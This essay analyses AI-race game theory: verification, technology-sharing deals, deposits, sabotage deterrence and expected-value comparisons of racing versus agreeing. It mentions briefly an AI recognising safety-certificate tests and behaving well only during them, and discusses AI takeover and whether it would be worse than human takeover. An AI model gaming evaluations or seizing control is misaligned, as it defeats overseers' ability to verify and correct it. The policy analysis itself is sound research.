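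Fear of disaster can make rivals deploy sooner if each thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a country gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of working as intended and its rival's a 75 percent chance. If D, the harm from a disaster, is 100, the lowest prize for which the country would deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 200, it falls to zero, so the country would deploy even if its only gain were keeping its rival from going first. A developer that sincerely fears disaster and distrusts its competitors may therefore be the quickest to deploy.

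Tan also argues that a limited accident would not stop the race, because it would only convince the countries that a disaster could be worse than they had thought. But it might also convince them that a disaster is more likely. If their estimate of π fell from 80 to 40 percent, the smallest prize for which they would deploy would double to 25. An accident might also persuade governments to change the rewards and penalties, which Tan accepts could slow the race.

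### Why the two models disagree

| | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Tan |
|---|---|---|
| If neither side goes ahead | Both avoid disaster | The model leaves this out |
| What a lead brings | Higher profits | The whole prize |
| How a rival can respond | By racing too | It can't, because the contest is over |
| Who suffers in a disaster | Both sides | Both sides |

The two models disagree mainly because they differ on whether holding back can prevent the disaster. Both make the two sides share the loss, so that does not explain the disagreement. Tan assumes that somebody is about to deploy, and so compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. If both countries could wait and get 0, neither would want to deploy alone for an expected loss of 6. The example would then become a stag hunt, and a worse disaster would strengthen the case for waiting.

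Restraint can be possible even when the winner takes everything. The simple calculation that gave the stag hunt threshold assumed such a prize, and neither faction wanted to build alone when the risk was high enough. But a winner-takes-all prize makes a breach harder to punish, because a country that has lost everything cannot retaliate, whereas a firm that loses some profit to a cheating rival can race in response.

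Being able to resume development makes that punishment possible, but restraint does not always require this ability. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can never restart, yet they still stop if they see each other's decisions immediately. They do so when the risk is so high that neither would want to continue alone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines the effect of making a disaster more likely, while Tan mainly examines the effect of making it more harmful. In both models, a high enough probability of disaster can delay dangerous development.

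The more hopeful model fits a period when rivals can see most of each other's progress and a lead of a few months is mainly a commercial advantage. Tan's model fits the last stage of a race, when one side believes the other is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. An agreement is therefore most likely to succeed if it begins well before that last stage and keeps the parties from entering it unprepared.

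### Checking for secret projects

If a secret project needs six months to gain a decisive lead, its rivals have six months to discover it, agree on a response and act. Inspections good enough for an ordinary treaty may therefore be too slow.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared AI computing follows the rules, and that it has no large undeclared projects. The study describes six largely independent methods:

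- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Network taps could intercept data passing between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use and show whether the declared work accounts for all of it.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could spy on suspected projects.

If each of the six methods had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would miss one in 64. But countries will probably be able to evade the three technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The three that rely on people could start sooner, and at the same hypothetical odds they would miss one violation in eight. Their real odds are unknown, and a loyal team might hide violations from them more often than that.

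Inspectors also need a rule that covers dangerous projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits on the computing power used to train a model, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to rely on a more direct test. A developer with better algorithms could build a dangerous model within such a limit. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a smaller project could escape them.

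Even accurate inspections could make a race more dangerous in its late stages. Tan expects them to reassure a leader while its rival is far from deploying AGI. But a lagging country might rush to deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat if inspections showed that its rival was almost ready. Verification would then work better alongside a promise to share the benefits of AGI.

### Growing in small steps

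Two countries could agree to expand their AI and military power in proportion, so that neither gets far ahead. If one grew too fast, the other would retaliate. Forethought thinks this could work if the countries can observe each other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future.

Suppose a country gains 10 points immediately from a breach but loses 2 points to retaliation in every later year. If it values each year 10 percent less than the year before, those losses add up to 18 points, so the breach leaves it worse off. If the breach lets it disable its rival, the rival cannot retaliate and the country keeps its gain.

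The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defenses, which might have let one side attack without fearing retaliation. They signed a treaty limiting those defenses so that both would remain vulnerable. Forethought suggests that AI powers might likewise preserve a way to disable each other's capabilities. That balance would fail if one power could secretly build a technology that protected it or gave it a decisive advantage.

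AI might help enforce a deal. Each country could put AI systems in charge of retaliation so that its leaders could not back down, or the two countries could jointly build a military force whose AI controllers would defend the agreement. Either way, both countries would have to be sure what the AI would do, which would require having already solved much of the alignment problem. Such systems might therefore protect a later deal to share control, but they could not safely enforce a pause today.

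### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A country that is behind might stop racing if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, studies a deal in which the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. If either breaks the deal, both start racing. If the deal holds, the leader will be first to develop transformative AI, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

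The leader could pay the laggard not to race instead of sharing technology, but the laggard would then fall further behind. Eventually it might be too weak to race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money. Sharing technology keeps the gap from growing, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race.

The deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example with high stakes, it lasts when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

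The idea comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb. By the draft's count, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have. The treaty is one reason, but some countries also relied on allies with nuclear weapons. There is evidence that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek a bomb, although joining the treaty seems to make them less likely to start a weapons program.

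An AI deal would need to clearly separate the technology that countries share from the technology they give up. That could be hard, because the same advances may make a model both more useful and more dangerous. Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot detect secret research, especially when accidents would do great harm or transformative AI is a long way off. If transformative AI is close, one secret success could decide the race. The country that is behind also has to accept that its rival will win. A country that expected the winner to have power over it would probably refuse without a share of the benefits.

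### Rewards and penalties

In Tan's model, promising the loser a large enough share of the prize makes each country wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. With the numbers used above, the loser would need 40 percent of the prize. A worse disaster would require a more equal split. If the disaster took 1,000 points from each country instead of 100, the loser would need about 49 percent.

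A promise to share the prize has to be kept after the winner has already won. A court could make a company keep its promise as long as the government remained more powerful than the company, but nobody could force a country that dominated all the others to keep its promise. Such promises are therefore least reliable when the winner's advantage is decisive, which is also when rivals most need them.

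A penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys would not cancel out, because the other side does not pay it. Tan proposes that developers deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Because the money is deposited in advance, no one would have to collect it after a catastrophe.

In the model, the penalty would have to be twice each side's loss from a disaster, because there are two sides to protect. Tan concedes that no company or country could put up that much if the disaster were global ruin. A smaller penalty still helps. With the earlier numbers, a penalty of 50 points would raise the smallest prize that would lead a country to deploy from 12.5 to 25.

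The certificate is a weak point because an AI that recognized the tests and behaved well during them might pass, and its developer would get the money back. A developer that expected to gain a decisive advantage might also accept the penalty. No higher authority can demand money from the US or Chinese government the way a government can from a company.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threats of sabotage, which would lead to a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on its data centers. Unlike the other proposals, this one does not require the rival's consent, and an attack could come before a breach gave the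 rival a decisive advantage.

The threat of sabotage requires a line that both sides recognize and can monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks has given as an example, would work as that line. AI is taking over research gradually, so it may never be obvious that a country has crossed the line, or it may become obvious only when there is little time left to react. Inspections would help, but a country might have to threaten sabotage to get them, and without them it would not know when to carry out the threat.

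Sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can return to a saved version of a damaged model, and that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the nuclear centrifuges it could have reached. In a few simulation exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly. A delay could still be useful if safety researchers used the time well, but the threat of delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for survival.

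Mistakes about what a rival is doing could be disastrous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a superintelligence project and attacks. The United States could also watch the chips closely but miss a new algorithm. It had been following Chinese AI for years, yet the capabilities of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Each side might also attack early for fear that the other was about to attack.

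Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival seemed close to an overwhelming advantage. In their view, the task is to make those threats less dangerous, for example by improving communication and building data centers far from cities. That is a good reason to prepare for such threats, but it does not show that the threats would keep anyone from racing.

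MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers. Rivals could see a breach sooner and would have more time to respond before it became decisive, but every country would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

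## How large the loss is beside what a winner would gain

No agreement about AI can rule out cheating, so a faction has to know how much cheating it can tolerate. That depends on how much it would lose by racing and gain by winning.

### A race and a deal on one scale

Suppose a faction scores its own victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's victory scores u, which is 1 minus the enmity in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, and a deal scores c. A race ends in disaster with probability r. If it doesn't, the faction wins with probability p. A deal ends in disaster with probability d, because somebody may still build advanced AI under it. The expected values are:

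race = (1 − r)(p + (1 − p)u)

deal = (1 − d)c

In an illustrative case, two equally matched factions each get nothing from the other's victory, so p is 0.5 and u is 0. A race carries a 30 percent risk of disaster and a deal carries 10 percent. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to each faction. If a deal gives each faction half of everything, and half is worth 0.5, the deal is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to each.

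This assumes that half of everything is exactly half as good as all of it, which economists call linear value. Most people would value a guaranteed half more highly than that, but the linear case shows what the danger alone contributes. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants only paperclips and another, half as powerful, that wants only staples. Without the risks above, the paperclip faction values a guaranteed two-thirds of all resources the same as a two-in-three chance of getting everything, so it has no reason to compromise. With those risks, it does have a reason, because the race is worth 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.47 to it and the split is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60.

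The same is true of any faction with linear values whose share equals its odds of winning. Apart from the danger, the deal and the race are worth the same, p + (1 − p)u, so the difference between them is

deal − race = (r − d)(p + (1 − p)u).

This is the conflict cost, the expected value a faction loses by fighting instead of settling. It is 0.10 in the example and would be zero if racing added no risk.

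Because racing is dangerous, a faction should also accept a share smaller than its odds of winning. In the example it should take any share above 39 percent, since 0.9 × 0.39 is about 0.35. The rival has the same minimum, so any split that gives the faction between 39 and 61 percent is better for both than a race. Even if both are overconfident and each believes it has a 64 percent chance of winning, each will still accept half.

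Even if the rival might break an even deal and leave the faction with nothing, the deal is better than racing as long as the chance of betrayal is below about 22 percent. At that chance, the deal is worth 0.78 × 0.45, or about 0.35, the same as racing. A betrayed faction might also be able to start racing again. If it then had a one-in-four chance of winning, at the usual 30 percent risk of disaster, it could accept up to about a 36 percent chance of betrayal.

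### How much risk a better chance of winning is worth

The 30 percent risk could come from choices that make sense to each faction separately. Suppose a careful race has a 10 percent risk of disaster. Each faction can cut precautions, which raises both its chance of winning and the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. If both do so, neither gains an advantage and the risk rises to 30 percent. The table gives one faction's expected value.

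| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Faction is careful | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Faction cuts precautions | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The two factions are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each faction gains 0.03 by cutting precautions, whatever its rival does, but when both cut them, each loses 0.10, more than three times as much.

A faction that expected no response from its rival would accept even more danger. To raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, it would let the risk of disaster rise from 10 to as much as 25 percent, because 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.75 × 0.6 both equal 0.45. This trade-off depends heavily on how the faction sees its rival. The next table assumes linear values and a share equal to the odds.

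| Value of a rival's victory (u) | Extra risk worth taking to raise the chance of winning from 50% to 60% | Even race at 30% risk | Deal at 10% risk | Chance of winning that would make the race as good as the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 0.35 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 10.6 points | 0.42 | 0.54 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 points | 0.53 | 0.68 | 93% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 0.67 | 0.86 | None |

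When u is 0.9, even certain victory would be worth only 0.70 at a 30 percent risk of disaster, less than the 0.86 the deal is worth. A faction that thinks well of its rival gains little by beating it and loses more in a disaster, because it would have liked the future whoever won. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a faction is no longer tempted to cut precautions once u is above about 0.23.

Weak factions have the most reason to gamble. If u is 0, a faction that could double its chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent would accept a rise in the risk of disaster from 10 to 55 percent. A favorite that could raise its chance from 90 to 100 percent would accept a rise in risk only from 10 to 19 percent.

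These limits apply when the extra danger is the same whoever wins. If a faction makes only its own AI more dangerous, as in the 2013 model, its carelessness does no harm when the rival wins. With u at 0.5, the faction would accept 7.5 extra points of risk instead of 5.6.

However, a better opinion of the rival can sometimes make racing more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, and that taking this into account could make breaking an agreement more tempting, particularly when the risk of disaster is low. For example, suppose the agreement is to build nothing at all, and that this is safe and worth 0.5. A race with a 10 percent risk of disaster is worth 0.45 if u is 0, but 0.54 if u is 0.2, because losing is less bad. At a 30 percent risk, the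 race is worth 0.35 or 0.42, so restraint is better in both cases.

### How likely a disaster is

To use the formula, a faction needs two estimates of the risk, one with a race and one without. But most surveys collect a single estimate that covers both possibilities.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes answers from 1,321 AI researchers who were asked in 2023 to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70. The wording of the question does not seem to explain the low median, because three of the four versions produced a median of 5 percent and the other produced 10, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

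The mean was 16 percent, which may be more useful here than the median because it is the probability of disaster someone would arrive at if they didn't know which researchers to believe and weighted them all equally. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, so its usefulness depends on whether those researchers know something the others don't.

Some individual estimates are much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure fits the formula better because it describes a world without an agreement, but it comes with no matching estimate for a world with one. The AI safety researcher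 Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at about 99 percent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which also notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

People also mean different things by doom. Axios lists extinction, the collapse of civilization and humanity's loss of control over society. A collapse from which people recovered should not score 0, so counting it as doom makes racing look worse than it is.

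Kauk also put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Answers rose with price, from about 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13 percent for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. These answers are weak evidence about the real risk, because the models were probably trained on the surveys of human experts. In their explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks independent judgment is unlikely to explain the models' agreement.

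The models also had to choose the single most likely cause of a disaster. They chose loss of control over AI in 88 percent of answers and competitive pressure in 10 percent. Competition may still be important, because a race can cause people to lose control.

The best available comparison between a fast and a slow world comes from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

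| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress increases the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller accidents would prompt governments to act before anything on this scale happened.

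If we apply the figures for 2100 to a race and a deal and set u to 0, an even race is worth 0.45 and an even deal 0.49. An 8 percent chance that the rival would break the deal and leave the faction with nothing would cancel the deal's advantage. But with the 75 percent risk that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives for a race, and the 10 percent used above for a deal, the deal would still be better than the race even with a 72 percent chance of betrayal. Two people who trusted China equally could therefore disagree about signing a treaty with it because they disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

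The panel's figures are an imperfect substitute for r and d. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, whereas an agreement might produce very powerful AI a few years late, which would probably be more dangerous. The survey's definition of catastrophe also excludes a takeover that killed few people but includes a pandemic from which the survivors recovered. The figures therefore support the claim that speed adds danger better than they support any particular value for the conflict cost.

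### How bad a rival's victory would be

The value of u depends on both the rival and what a faction cares about. The essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* argues that a future run by the Chinese Communist Party might provide reasonable welfare for most beings, but would probably miss far greater value that could come from continued moral progress and a liberal society. It attributes this more to the party's system of government than to Chinese values.

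Someone who mainly wants people to be safe, healthy and prosperous might score that future at 0.8. Someone who hopes to fill many galaxies with the best possible lives might score it at 0.01, because in their view a fairly good future is worth only a tiny fraction of an excellent one. Even if they agreed about everything the party would do, the second person would accept nearly 15 extra percentage points of risk to raise the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, while the first would accept only about 2.

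But a standard that demanding should also lower the score people give their own side's victory. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argues that a nearly ideal future is a narrow target, so a person's own compatriots might miss it too. Suppose she thinks her country's victory would achieve 2 percent of the value of the best possible future, and a rival's victory 1 percent. The rival's victory is half as good as her country's, so u is 0.5. She has much less reason to gamble than if she compared the rival's victory with a perfect future.

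If almost nobody would come to agree after thinking about their values for long enough, a rival's victory could be nearly as bad as a misaligned AI. If humans would come to agree and AIs often would too, a misaligned AI might not be so bad. Forethought finds both possibilities more likely than the common assumption that humans would agree with each other but AIs would not agree with them. If that assumption were true, it would be a good reason to put a rival's victory near 1 and a disaster near 0.

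*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* also questions the score for disaster. It argues that people who see almost no value in a future run by unaligned AI often have a stereotype in mind, such as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It quotes Christiano's observation that people often feel instinctively that humanity should welcome the AI systems that succeed it, though he did not think this intuition settled the matter.

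Racing becomes more attractive to a faction if it thinks a misaligned AI's future would be less bad. Suppose the faction scores its own victory at 1, a rival's victory at 0.5, and a misaligned AI's future at 0.25 instead of 0. The rival's victory is then a third of the way from disaster to the faction's own victory (0.25/0.75), so u falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The extra risk worth taking for a ten-point increase in the chance of winning rises from 5.6 to 8.2 points.

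A rival who took over the world could be worse than a misaligned AI that did. Tom Davidson compares the two in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), where the human takeover is by a person or small group using AI. He leans toward the AI being less bad. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behavior, and that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people.

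An AI that seized power would have to be a training failure, so it would probably be worse than the average AI. Davidson replies that training might have failed mainly to make the AI accept human control, and that the AI could still have fairly good values. A person who seized the world would also be worse than the average person, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI.

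Davidson's argument relies heavily on AI systems continuing to resemble the pleasant assistants of early 2025. He admits that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and that such systems might use the future for something with almost no value to people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average.

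Even if Davidson is right, his comparison applies only to some rivals. It fits a dictator who used AI to escape every check on his power, but not a competing company under a working government or a coalition of states that had to answer to each other. If a faction scored such a dictator at 0.1 and a misaligned AI at 0.25, u would be −0.2, and the faction would accept about 21 extra percentage points of risk to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. For most other rivals, u is probably well above 0, because people would survive and could still pursue much of what they value.

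Some of the fear of a rival's victory is fear of an AI takeover. In the discussion under *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, one commenter attributed perhaps two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a higher risk of takeover and the rest to a worse future without one. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asked whether workers at Chinese labs had ever resigned over safety, as some have at OpenAI. That commenter favored the United States but thought neither government was close to responsible or benevolent enough to be trusted with humanity's future.

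In this example, a more careless rival raises the extra risk a faction would accept by only about one percentage point. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 percent if the faction comes first and 15 percent if the rival does. With u at 0.5, the faction would accept 6.6 extra points of risk for a ten-point better chance of winning, compared with 5.6 when both carry a 10 percent risk. With u at 0.9, it would accept 1.9 points instead of 0.9. If cutting its own precautions adds more risk than that, the faction defeats the purpose of keeping AI out of careless hands.

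A faction's own victory may also turn out worse than it hopes. If AI progress is rapid, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute see a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Suppose a democracy values a victory at 1 if the winner is democratic and 0.2 if the winner is authoritarian, and has a one-in-four chance of becoming just as authoritarian as its rival after it wins. Its own victory is then worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. The rival's victory, at 0.2, is worth a quarter of that, so u rises from 0.2 to 0.25. This is enough to remove the temptation to cut precautions in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

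### Where fighting does better

Racing can easily be better than giving up. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, and was surprised to find that racing was better than not racing. The formula can give the same result if the only alternative is to let the rival win. With u at 0.2 and the usual risks, an even race is worth 0.42, compared with 0.18 for letting the rival win. A deal is worth more, at 0.54, but the faction can choose it only if the rival agrees.

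A compromise also offers little if racing adds almost no danger. Suppose u is 0 and the risk is 12 percent with a race and 10 percent with a deal. The race is worth 0.44 and the deal 0.45, so about a 2 percent chance of betrayal cancels the deal's advantage. Racing could add this little danger if the most important precautions slowed developers so little that they would take them anyway. A deal could even be more dangerous than a race, for example if it put a less careful partner in charge. A faction with linear values should then refuse a share equal to its odds of winning.

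A faction that is almost certain to win should reject an even split. If its chance of winning is 95 percent and the risks are again 30 percent in a race and 10 percent under a deal, racing is worth 0.67 to it and an even split is worth 0.45. It should still accept a deal that gives it at least 74 percent, and its rival should accept as little as 4 percent. But a leader this far ahead may not need to cut precautions. If it can race at the same 10 percent risk as a deal, it has no reason to accept less than 95 percent.

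Factions that place little value on a partial share are the hardest to satisfy with a deal. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would then be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, while an even chance of getting everything would be worth half as much. If a deal to split matter evenly were perfectly safe, such a faction would prefer it to racing only if the race carried more than a 50 percent risk of disaster. If the deal carried a 10 percent risk, that threshold would rise to 55 percent.

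With the usual 30 and 10 percent risks, this faction would insist on at least 62 percent of everything. A rival with linear values would insist on 39 percent, so together they would demand slightly more than 100 percent. Tomasik thinks few people have values like the first faction's. A more common case might be a leader who wants to rule the world's dominant power and sees no value in being one of two equals.

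Even these factions could avoid a race by developing AI together carefully and drawing lots for who controls it. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, an even lottery is worth 0.45 to each faction, compared with 0.35 for the race, no matter how little they value a half share. But the loser would have to hand everything to its rival, so it would have a strong reason to break the agreement once it knew the result.

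Linear values may also become more common. Forethought expects very rich people to turn toward whatever they can keep wanting more of, and thinks long AI-assisted reflection might have a similar effect. It considers large gains from trade unlikely among people who have linear values and care about the far future as much as the present. Without such gains, their main reason to settle would be the danger of the race.
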